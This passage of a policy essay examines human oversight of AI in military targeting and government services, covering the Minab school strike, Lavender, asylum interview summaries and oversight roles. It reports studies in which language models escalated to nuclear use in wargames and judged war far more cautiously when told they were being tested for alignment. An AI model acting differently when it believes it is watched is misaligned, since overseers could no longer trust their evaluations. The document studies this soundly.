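Both chambers' draft defence bills would require the Pentagon to release the findings. The House version sets a deadline of 30 days after the investigation is completed, so the 30 days would not begin while the department called it ongoing.

#### What seems to have gone wrong

The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the inquiry. Other outlets have retold it, but that doesn't make it better confirmed. By this account, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground there years before the strike. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an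 AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). The database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Officials also blamed haste, because the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault that left less time to finalise targets. It had also cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

#### What is known about AI's part

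Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Three sources gave CNN a different account, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises. They said the target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were general reminders about old records and staff expected the software to notice this particular contradiction. If the software gave no useful warning, the military needs better alerts,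 but if officials dismissed the warnings, it needs a rule that stops a nomination until somebody has answered them.

No public finding shows that a language model summarised, ranked or nominated the school. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. "Reliance on AI" could refer to Maven's databases and image analysis, and the Times's description of Claude concerns its general use, not this target. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting. A good question would be whether the file on the school contained any generated text.

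The reported error would have been hard to catch by checking AI output. An accurate AI summary of the database would have repeated the mistake, and a reviewer who compared the summary with the database would have found that they matched. To catch it, someone had to compare recent satellite images with older ones. According to Semafor, without this comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

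Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They may well catch the next wrongly labelled school. But officials described an expectation at Central Command that the software would flag anything wrong, and these tools could encourage it.

### How long does each decision get?

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 target recommendations in a day and has three reviewers, who each work ten hours. Together they have 30 hours, or 108 seconds per recommendation. If two of them have to look at each one, each reviewer has 54 seconds to do so.

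In 108 seconds, a reviewer can read a one-page nomination and confirm that the coordinates match the map. Opening the newest image, comparing it with an older one and looking for reports of civilians might take 20 minutes. At that pace, the three reviewers could check 90 of the day's 1,000 recommendations, and checking all of them would take 34 reviewers.

They could also divide their time unequally. If they gave 900 apparently simple cases one minute each, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. But the school in Minab could easily have ended up among the simple cases, because the database listed it as a military facility.

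US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That figure doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, because planners may have prepared many of the targets long beforehand and the number of reviewers isn't public.

The best-known report of very short reviews comes from Gaza. *Lavender*, published by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. It was a classification system, not generative AI. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the officers, reviewers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

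The Israeli military disputed this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender was, but they don't contradict each other on how targets were checked, because an army can have such a rule while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on a name.

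If the officers' figures were right, 1,000 approvals would include about 100 people the system had wrongly identified, and confirming that each person was a man would catch very few of these errors. More time would help only if reviewers used it to examine different evidence. A headquarters can make that possible by limiting each day's recommendations to the number its reviewers can investigate.

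### What wargames show about the models

Researchers have tested how language models handle military decisions by having them play wargames, simulated conflicts in which each player chooses moves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

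At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and the other two resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. They de-escalated only by reducing the violence.

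GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, a headquarters that tested a model only without time pressure could misjudge the advice it would give in a crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios in many variants and asked each version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model, but chose to use them in under 2%. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United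 States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

The finding about consistency is the most useful for oversight. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the escalation prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once gets one confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might contradict it. Asking several times would take little effort and expose some of this instability, although a model can also be consistently wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

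Earlier models had similar problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, and most took sudden violent or nuclear action on rare occasions. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

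#### What a simulation can't show

The results depend heavily on the study design. Nuclear use appeared in under 2% of Jensen's responses but in 95% of Payne's games, partly because each game gives the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from the rival player, the models and the scenarios, in some of which players were told that their opportunity might not come again.

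*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian victims were the strongest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive, but an army that tells a model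 it is being tested may measure more restraint than the model will show in use.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same scenarios, so their results can't show whether officers would have done better. They also tested general models without the documents, instructions and tools that a headquarters would add. The models in these studies made the choice themselves, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The practical question is therefore how a recommendation affects the person who receives it, which simulations between models can't show.

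### Does decision support widen judgement or narrow it?

Supporters of military AI point out that nobody can read every report from a war, so officers without AI also miss things, and they choose what to read by habit or according to who is most insistent. In a 2019 strike at Barisha, Syria, Maven flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed. Such a detection is useful, although it can't by itself establish who is in the vehicle. People also make terrible mistakes when they reject sound information, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.

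The Minab case supports arguments for more software as well as for less. The analyst's 2019 observation was stored in a system that the targeting database couldn't access. A tool that searched both could have alerted the officer who approved the target to the playground. Maven is replacing many separate systems with one, which should make such connections easier, but a wrong label in a shared database also reaches more people.

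Commanders who can produce more recommendations with AI will be under pressure to strike more targets, so they may never get the extra time to think that its speed could give them. Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser, has argued that this speed should make more room for human judgement. If a summary takes 15 seconds instead of hours, staff can spend those hours on doubtful cases. In the war with Iran, though, the opening assault left less time for finalising targets, even with Maven.

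Decision support can narrow judgement even when the software is accurate. A commander given three options will usually debate only those three. If the best choice is to wait a day and the model doesn't list it, that choice can be missed without anyone deciding against it. Similarly, analysts given ranked reports may never open the ones at the bottom.

Moore has also given an example of how a question can narrow the answer. The account comes from the Young Journalists Club (2026), an Iranian state outlet that is openly hostile to the US military, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the source. A soldier suspects a house and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. He asks an AI system for evidence to support this idea rather than testing it, and within seconds he has 15,000 items that appear to support it. The house may still be the wrong target, because many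 of the items could come from one original source and he asked only for supporting evidence.

This seems the most serious objection, because a more accurate model wouldn't solve it. A headquarters can do something about it by requiring a search for contrary evidence before each nomination, ideally by someone who didn't propose the target. For the warehouse, that officer would ask for every report suggesting that civilians use the building, and the informant's account of the families sleeping inside would be much more likely to reach the commander.

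## Which expertise does oversight need?

Generated summaries contain different kinds of fault, and no single profession trains people to see them all. Translated reports raise the same difficulty. An officer who looks for evidence against striking a warehouse may find an informant's report, but can't tell whether a translator turned "families are sleeping there" into "families slept there". Someone who speaks the informant's language could tell, but might not know how much the tense matters to a military lawyer.

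### Seven specialists and one asylum interview

The UK Home Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews became operational on 27 April 2026, according to Norris, the minister responsible. It condenses transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more.

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer, through an interpreter, that a militia threatened to kill her after her brother deserted from it. She went to the police, who sent her home. She then spent two months with an aunt in another city, until strangers came asking for her. According to the summary, she received threats from a militia, has not suffered physical harm, and lived safely with an aunt before leaving the country.

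A caseworker who has read the transcript would notice that the summary leaves out the police. Whether the authorities would protect the claimant is central to her case, so an experienced caseworker would look for it.

A linguist might question the word "safely" because the summary attributes it to the applicant when it came from the interviewer. On the recording, the interviewer asks, "And you were safe there?" The applicant hesitates, then starts talking about the strangers. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) describes a similar fault in a different task, machine interpreting between English and Chinese. In a spontaneous interview, two people's speech could run together, so that the translation no longer showed who was speaking and could reverse the meaning. For the stronger systems, the deeper problem was following the context, which better speech recognition alone would not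 fix.

The linguist needs the recording because the transcript may already contain the mistake. Other staff may not see why this matters. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), which looks at language models in emergencies, reports that some users want a word-for-word translation because they think it is more accurate, although individual words don't always carry the core meaning. People may also assume that a dialect is only an accent.

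A lawyer would object to the statement that the applicant has not suffered physical harm. It is true, but the legal test is whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution, which depends on what might happen if she went back. A caseworker who reads that statement first may start with the wrong question. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, argues that a decision may be unlawful if it relies on a summary that left out relevant facts. A lawyer would also want to read the prompt to see whether it asks about future danger. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt.

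None of these three could tell from one file whether the tool makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Specialists rejected 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's 2024 pilot, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that how those errors are distributed by nationality, language and complexity is unknown. A statistician could design a check large enough to find out, and could stop colleagues from reading too much into a small one. Suppose the error rate is 9% in every language, and the team checks 20 summaries in each of ten languages. For any one language, there is about a 10% chance that four or more summaries will be faulty, over twice the expected number, and there is about a 65% chance that this will happen by chance in at least one of the ten.

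A human-factors psychologist studies the caseworkers instead of the text. None of the users the Home Office interviewed in the pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. A psychologist would give this little weight, because people are often poor judges of what has influenced them, and would check how long users kept the transcript open. Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Both statements could be true if staff must read the transcript but need not compare it with the summary. The department's quality checks assess whether staff considered every document submitted, but they don't establish how carefully anyone read the documents.

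A security specialist would look for manipulated input. The Home Office's own staff conduct the interviews, so outsiders have little opportunity to hide instructions in a transcript. They would have more if the tool also read documents that applicants or others submit. The specialist would also ask who can edit the prompt, since Open Rights Group sees no guarantee that it stays the same from case to case.

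A records officer would ask which records will still exist if the woman appeals next year. Johari (2026) argues that the tool reconstructs an applicant's account without showing where its version differs from the source. If the department keeps the transcript but deletes the summary, a judge could see what she said but not what the caseworker read.

### The same specialists at the warehouse

The summary of reports about the warehouse could contain similar faults. Some of the faults in this table come from the earlier example, and the rest are other possible faults.

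| Specialist | Possible fault | How they could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Regional analyst | The summary leaves out the informant | Reading the original reports |
| Linguist | "Supplies" in the intercepted message meant food | Listening to the message |
| Military lawyer | "May be a supply point" has become "is" | Comparing the summary with the drone operator's report |
| Statistician | The tool drops informants' reports more often than drone reports | Comparing hundreds of summaries with their sources |
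| Human-factors psychologist | Officers stop opening the sources late in a night shift | Observing shifts and studying access logs |
| Security specialist | The enemy sent the message for others to intercept | Tracing its origin with intelligence staff |
| Records officer | A note about civilians is in a system the tool can't search | Listing which systems feed the tool |

A headquarters can't assemble seven people for every summary. The analyst and the lawyer can look at individual targets, while most of the others have to do their work beforehand or on samples. Everyone also needs security clearance, which narrows the choice. The person who best understands the local dialect, for example, may be a recent refugee without clearance.

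### Combining what they see

Specialists working alone would probably each design a different test. A caseworker might choose typical interviews, a lawyer might choose difficult claims, and a statistician might draw a random sample. The security specialist would plant hidden instructions. A joint test can include some of each, so that it estimates the normal error rate and also covers rare but serious faults.

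Before anyone runs the tool, caseworkers and a lawyer can list the facts that each summary has to contain, while a linguist checks the transcripts against the recordings. If they saw the summaries first, they might overlook the same facts the model left out. The list would also provide the definition of accuracy that the legal opinion found missing from the Home Office's published results. The opinion says quality should mean how well a tool identifies the facts that matter to the claim.

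Specialists also need to review incidents together, because the person who notices an error may be wrong about its cause. If the applicant's solicitor complains about the word "safely", a caseworker will probably blame the model. The linguist may find that the interpreter said it, so changing the model would achieve nothing. If the model did add the word, the statistician can look for the same fault in other cases, provided that the records officer has kept the summaries. In the framework that Gaube and colleagues apply to air traffic control, safety engineers link controllers and developers by tracing the causes of problems that controllers report and turning them into technical specifications.

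An overseer who finds a risk may have no power to deal with it. Gaube and colleagues expect such overseers to pass the risk to another layer of oversight. They should have a right to do so, because a manager who needs the backlog cleared may not want to forward a complaint about the tool. A reasonable rule would let any of the seven write directly to whoever can suspend the tool and get a written answer by a fixed date.

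The Home Office has an inbox for reporting errors in its policy search tool, and Norris said in April that the department was setting out the same approach for the summaries. Alsherif and Deen call this oversight internal and reactive. An inbox is still useful if someone with authority reads it promptly, but that didn't happen with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

### What counts as competence?

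*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a seminar held in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The 29 listed participants were nearly all academics and included computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. One working group suggested assessing overseers on their knowledge of the subject, the AI model and the oversight task. A caseworker could know asylum law thoroughly but not know that language models tend to leave things out, or when to disregard a summary.

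The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of the seminar, matches the competence an overseer needs to the job they do. One of its examples is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager trained in judging applicants looks for the problem in individual recordings. A technician watches for shifts in scores between groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem amounts to unfair treatment. An asylum service would need a similar division of work, since poor sound could also affect its transcripts.

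One person can also combine two kinds of competence. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues suggest that experienced controllers with technical training could oversee the system as a whole. Training experienced staff in this way seems better than giving everyone a general course on AI, because domain knowledge helped reviewers more consistently in the experiments. But the framework is a proposal, and its developers worked through four examples without measuring whether mixed teams catch more errors than caseworkers alone.

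Some useful knowledge comes from outside the professions. In a talk at the seminar, Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University described how ordinary users find harms that formal audits often miss. The asylum applicant could correct "lived safely" in a minute if she saw the summary. According to the legal opinion, fairness entitles her to see it.

### Do qualified evaluators exist?

Relins and Birks argue that agencies which promise "expert evaluation" of general-purpose AI are relying on "expertise that does not yet exist". An expert needs agreed criteria, established methods and earlier findings, and they think public services have none of these for such systems. No group of people has meaningful experience of solving these problems in practice, either.

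The Home Office's pilot is evidence that some useful evaluation is already possible. The department had technical specialists check every summary, compared 334 cases from staff who had the tool with 95 from staff who did not, and ran its usual quality checks on a sample of decisions. In an earlier answer, Norris said that a Cabinet Office evaluation body had reviewed and agreed the methods. Subject experts have continued to test the policy search tool with the department's country information team.

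The pilot had serious weaknesses. The published account doesn't state what the technical specialists counted as inaccurate, or whether any of them knew asylum law. The often-repeated figure that 23% of users lacked full confidence in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. The pilot's numbers were also too small to test fully for differences between groups of applicants. For the policy search tool, the pilot measured users' confidence in its accuracy, which is a poor substitute for checking the answers. But a lawyer and a statistician, given a larger sample, could have corrected most of this with existing methods.

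Relins and Birks are more convincing about general-purpose models themselves. They cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot currently give confident assurance that a system is safe. A good result for asylum summaries would be weak evidence of how well the same model summarises child protection files, or of how its next version would perform. A department can therefore find people to evaluate one tool for one task, but nobody can certify a chatbot for everything staff might ask it.

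Relins and Birks's own solution also assumes that some evaluators exist. They propose an independent regulator to pool this scarce expertise, because most police forces can't scrutinise suppliers' claims, and cite national AI safety institutes as evidence that this is feasible. Pooling makes sense for people who design experiments and study how models fail, but the regulator would still have to borrow police officers or caseworkers to define a good summary. Relins and Birks recognise that the regulator might become the only organisation able to judge its own evaluations, so they want it to publish its methods and findings.

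### The price of a large team

Suppose a department wants to check 300 summaries, and each takes 45 minutes to compare with its transcript. If all seven specialists read everything, the work takes 1,575 hours. If one of them, a caseworker, reads all 300 and the other six each read 30 that raise questions in their field, it takes 360 hours. The second arrangement depends on the caseworker recognising which summaries to pass on. Adding a few randomly chosen summaries to each specialist's share would help catch what the caseworker misses.

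Delay is harder to reduce. Seven people are difficult to schedule, and a supplier may release a new version before they finish reviewing the old one. An agency could let a caseworker and a technician approve minor changes, and bring in the whole team for a new model or a new use. A small council can't employ a linguist for every language its residents speak, so it would have to share specialists or buy their time.

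In larger teams, each person can also more easily assume that somebody else has checked. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in the hiring example they documented, which had only two formally designated overseers. They identify a similar danger in air traffic control, where the division of responsibilities between a controller and a supervisor can be unclear. With the asylum summary, the lawyer may assume that the caseworker has verified the facts, while the caseworker takes the lawyer's silence as approval. Giving each specialist a written question to answer reduces this risk, as long as one person remains responsible for the decision to use the tool.

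These costs are hard to justify for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but they look more reasonable for one used for asylum claims, where a mistake could send someone back to torture. Even there, an agency could start with a caseworker, a lawyer and someone who understands the model, and call on the others for particular tests.

### The workforce in 2025 and 2026

Many agencies would probably struggle to assemble even that smaller team. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has reported difficulty hiring AI staff. Part of the problem may be that agencies train people to use AI more than to doubt it. Alsherif and Deen say that the UK minister, when asked about training for the asylum tools, cited a generic package called "AI for all" and gave no detail on its content, length or assessment. They want guidance specific to asylum cases, which would be more likely to teach a caseworker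 to look for the missing police report.

The Pentagon has a similar problem on a much larger scale. Maj. Clark of the US Marine Corps told a MeriTalk event in July 2026 that "training is really the key" to GenAI.mil. He was talking mainly about adoption, and wanted staff to feel comfortable with the technology and see how it could help in their daily work. Someone who understands a tool may also use it more carefully, but an officer who is comfortable with AI summaries could just as easily check fewer of them.

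By June, only 50,000 people had signed up for the Pentagon's hour-long course, roughly one in 30 of the platform's users at the time. The share with some training could be much higher, because other courses may exist and units may run their own. No public figure shows how many users can spot a faulty summary.

The Pentagon has been cutting some of the specialists it would need. Its operational testing office examines whether equipment works in the hands of the people who will use it, which is close to what a joint test of an AI tool requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The administration's proposed budget cut would probably shrink it further, while the Senate's defence bill would give it more AI systems to assess. A smaller office could concentrate on the most dangerous systems, but would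 then have little time for a tool that summarises intelligence reports.

When officials described the Minab inquiry, they mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff, whose job is to ask who uses a building now. Nobody has shown that these cuts caused the strike. Palantir's newer tools may flag more contradictions in target files, but the military will have fewer specialists to investigate them.

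## Who holds which oversight role?

Oversight roles differ in what a person watches, what they can stop and whom they answer to. A linguist who finds a mistranslation in a target file, for example, often has to rely on someone else to correct the file, hold the strike or withdraw the translation tool. A fault can get through when the person who sees it cannot reach the person who can stop it.

### From the user to the legislature

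A user prompts the system and uses its output. An assigned reviewer checks output that other people will rely on, such as summaries for a team of caseworkers. Both see one case at a time. The system owner runs the tool for an office or programme and should see results across many cases. An accountable senior official answers for all the AI in an organisation, or in a large part of one.

A commander has authority over a mission and the people and tools assigned to it. Legal advisers tell the commander whether a plan is lawful. Additional Protocol I requires states to make these advisers available, but the commander still decides. An independent tester measures how well a system works and should not report to anyone who needs the system to pass. The supplier builds or sells the system. Bodies outside the organisation's chain of command, such as auditors, courts and legislatures, examine all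 of this.

| Role | What it watches | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The output they asked for | Their own use of that output | Line manager |
| Assigned reviewer | Output that others will rely on | An output or action before it takes effect | System owner, or a manager outside the team |
| System owner | The tool's results across many cases | The tool, in one office or programme | Accountable senior official |
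| Accountable senior official | All AI uses in the organisation | Any use that breaks the rules | Agency head or minister |
| Commander | A mission and the staff's recommendations | An attack, or a tool within the command | Higher commander |
| Legal adviser | Whether a plan or use is lawful | Nothing directly, but can object and escalate | Commander and the legal service |
| Independent tester | Performance under test | Usually nothing directly, but a bad result can delay approval | Someone outside the project |
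| Supplier | The model, and whatever usage data the contract allows | A model version, or uses the contract prohibits | Customers, owners and regulators |
| Inspector general or auditor | Records and programmes, usually afterwards | Nothing directly, but can publish findings | Legislature, and sometimes the agency head |
| Court | A disputed decision or policy | That decision or policy | Higher courts |
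| Legislature | Laws, budgets and official reports | A whole programme | Voters |

These powers are typical, but local rules can widen or narrow them. People who see individual outputs can generally stop only those outputs. The decision to withdraw a tool belongs to people who mostly see reports about it.

Suppose a caseworker has to restore a missing hospital letter to an AI-generated benefits summary for the third time in a month. She can correct that file, but the tool will keep leaving letters out of her colleagues' files. The system owner could suspend the tool that afternoon if someone reported the corrections. If the owner refuses because the office is behind on its claims, the senior official can overrule them. An auditor might find the same pattern a year later, and a court could reopen one claimant's case, but by then many other claimants would have lost payments.

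### Posts that governments have created

US civil agencies follow M-25-21, whose full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum requires each agency to have a chief AI officer senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders. This officer sets up the process for identifying high-impact uses and can reverse a colleague's decision that a use isn't high-impact.

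Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum safeguard, such as testing before launch, and the officer can't delegate that power. A waiver needs a written finding that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

Someone else usually accepts the risk of a particular system. The memorandum calls for trained officials to do this at the "lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. Before signing, the official receives comments from an independent reviewer, a colleague who took no part in developing the system.

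The memorandum gives this reviewer no power to block the signature. If the reviewer of a benefits tool writes that nobody has measured how often the tool omits medical letters, the official can read the comment and sign anyway. The comment is still useful, because an inspector could later use it to show that the official knew the omissions had not been measured.

Under JSP 936, each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and every AI project must identify its officer. Leaders of medium- and high-risk projects must tell the officer about them. Large or risky projects should also have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. Each organisation's executive board sends an annual statement of assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

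When a system moves from its developers to an operational unit, the directive also requires the receiving organisation's senior officer to understand and accept the risk. A similar rule for GenAI.mil would help a sergeant who inherits a predecessor's AI agent.

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024 and gave agencies 90 days to name accountable officials. These officials implement the policy and tell the government's digital agency about new high-risk uses. Under the first version, agencies could also make them responsible for individual AI tools but didn't have to, so an agency could comply without naming anyone responsible for a particular summarising tool. A second version, in force since December 2025, closes much of that gap by requiring an accountable owner for each use within its scope, but neither version covers defence.

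The EU AI Act creates no equivalent post. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight of a high-risk system to competent, trained people with authority, but it places the duty to suspend the system on the organisation. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the national regulator. The article doesn't specify who inside a benefits agency gives the order to stop. An agency could let its overseers reject individual summaries but have nobody who can switch the tool off outside office hours.

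### When one person has two roles, or nobody has one

Chief AI officers in the United States have two duties that can conflict. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that they must ensure compliance with AI policies and champion their agency's AI strategy. A White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, emphasizes promotion, calling them "change agents and AI advocates". An officer who is judged on the number of tools launched has a reason to grant a waiver for a tool that isn't ready.

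Combining the jobs may have advantages. Programme managers may pay more attention to an officer who can help them get a tool than to one who only sends forms. The duty to publish waivers also allows some outside scrutiny. But an agency could keep these advantages and still require a second person, such as the deputy secretary who chairs its AI governance board, to agree to each waiver.

British senior officers can face a similar conflict. JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and makes the senior officer responsible for ensuring that the organisation identifies and manages the resulting risks. If that officer is also responsible for the operation's success, there may be nobody independent considering the ethical risks. The independent assurance that the directive recommends for risky projects would help, provided the people doing it can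 take a disagreement to someone other than that officer.

On GenAI.mil, the person who builds an agent is probably also its user, reviewer and owner. Other oversight roles have no holder. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, nobody was in a position to look for patterns of error in notes written with chat tools. JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until a review "at the appropriate level". That passage doesn't specify who gives the order, so an operator on a night shift could lose an hour finding out.

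FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, demand further review and accept responsibility when it fails. He wants agencies to settle this before deployment. The timing matters because once an office depends on a tool, whoever suspends it will also have to explain the backlog.

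### The moral crumple zone

Ben Green's warning that agencies can shift blame onto front-line officials resembles an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes how people blame an accident on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

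One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators believed it had closed. Their mistakes made the accident worse, but they were working from a misleading panel that somebody else had designed.

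Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

Neither case involved generative AI, and two accidents are too few to establish how often this happens. But the benefits official with six minutes per file is in a similar position. The official signed the decision, but the summary omitted the hospital letter and a manager set the pace. If the claimant complains, the easiest response is to discipline the official and keep using the tool.

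Responsibility arguably has to rest with a named human, because a language model can't lose its job, stand trial or apologise to a family. If an agency could blame the software, its managers would also have less reason to test it. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 likewise states that people, as "unique moral agents", remain responsible for the lawful and ethical use of AI.

This reply is right, but it leaves open which human is responsible. The same directive also states that the operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour, and it requires named people to be responsible for contributing factors such as the quality of training data. Under that approach, the benefits agency would also look at the manager who set the pace, the owner who never sampled the summaries and the official who accepted the risk.

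The law on commanders similarly links blame to the power to act. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to take feasible steps within their power. The rule covers people's crimes, not software faults, but its test of knowledge and power to act would suit both.

Limited control can also become an excuse. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Federal investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's safety culture. She deserved some of the blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job in which most people's attention would eventually drift.

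The chief constable of West Midlands Police fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone less well, because he had authority over how the force checked its intelligence. He lost his post partly over a reference to a nonexistent football match, which Copilot had generated. A junior analyst who was ordered to finish the assessment within the hour and then lost their job over the same reference would fit the description much better.

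### Inspectors, auditors, courts and legislatures

Someone outside the organisation may have to determine who is to blame, because the people who set the pace of work often run the internal inquiry too. DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, a guide from a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces, groups parliamentary committees, government watchdogs, internal audit units, ombudsmen and independent commissions as overseers. Their powers differ greatly. An internal audit unit works for the organisation it examines, while a parliamentary committee may be able to block its funding.

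US inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They can demand records and publish what they find, but they can't order anyone to withdraw a tool. The president can remove them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including those for the defence and veterans' departments. The office at the veterans' department still published its critical review of the chat tools in 2026, so a dismissal doesn't necessarily stop the work. It may, however, make the next inspector more cautious.

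Courts have more power over a single decision because a judge can cancel it. But someone has to bring the case, and an asylum applicant who never sees the AI summary may not know there is anything to challenge.

A legislature can change the law, withhold funds and demand documents, but it depends on the government for information. Congress, for example, is still waiting for the final report on the Minab school strike. DCAF suggests that defence ministries publish assessments of their AI systems' impact and that oversight bodies set up whistleblower protections. Whistleblowers are particularly important in classified work, where a committee may not know that a system exists and so can't request its records.

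### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the supplier's role

A supplier can limit how a customer uses a model by prohibiting uses in the contract, training the model to refuse certain requests, or stopping the service. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier should be able to limit lawful military uses.

The Department of War began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

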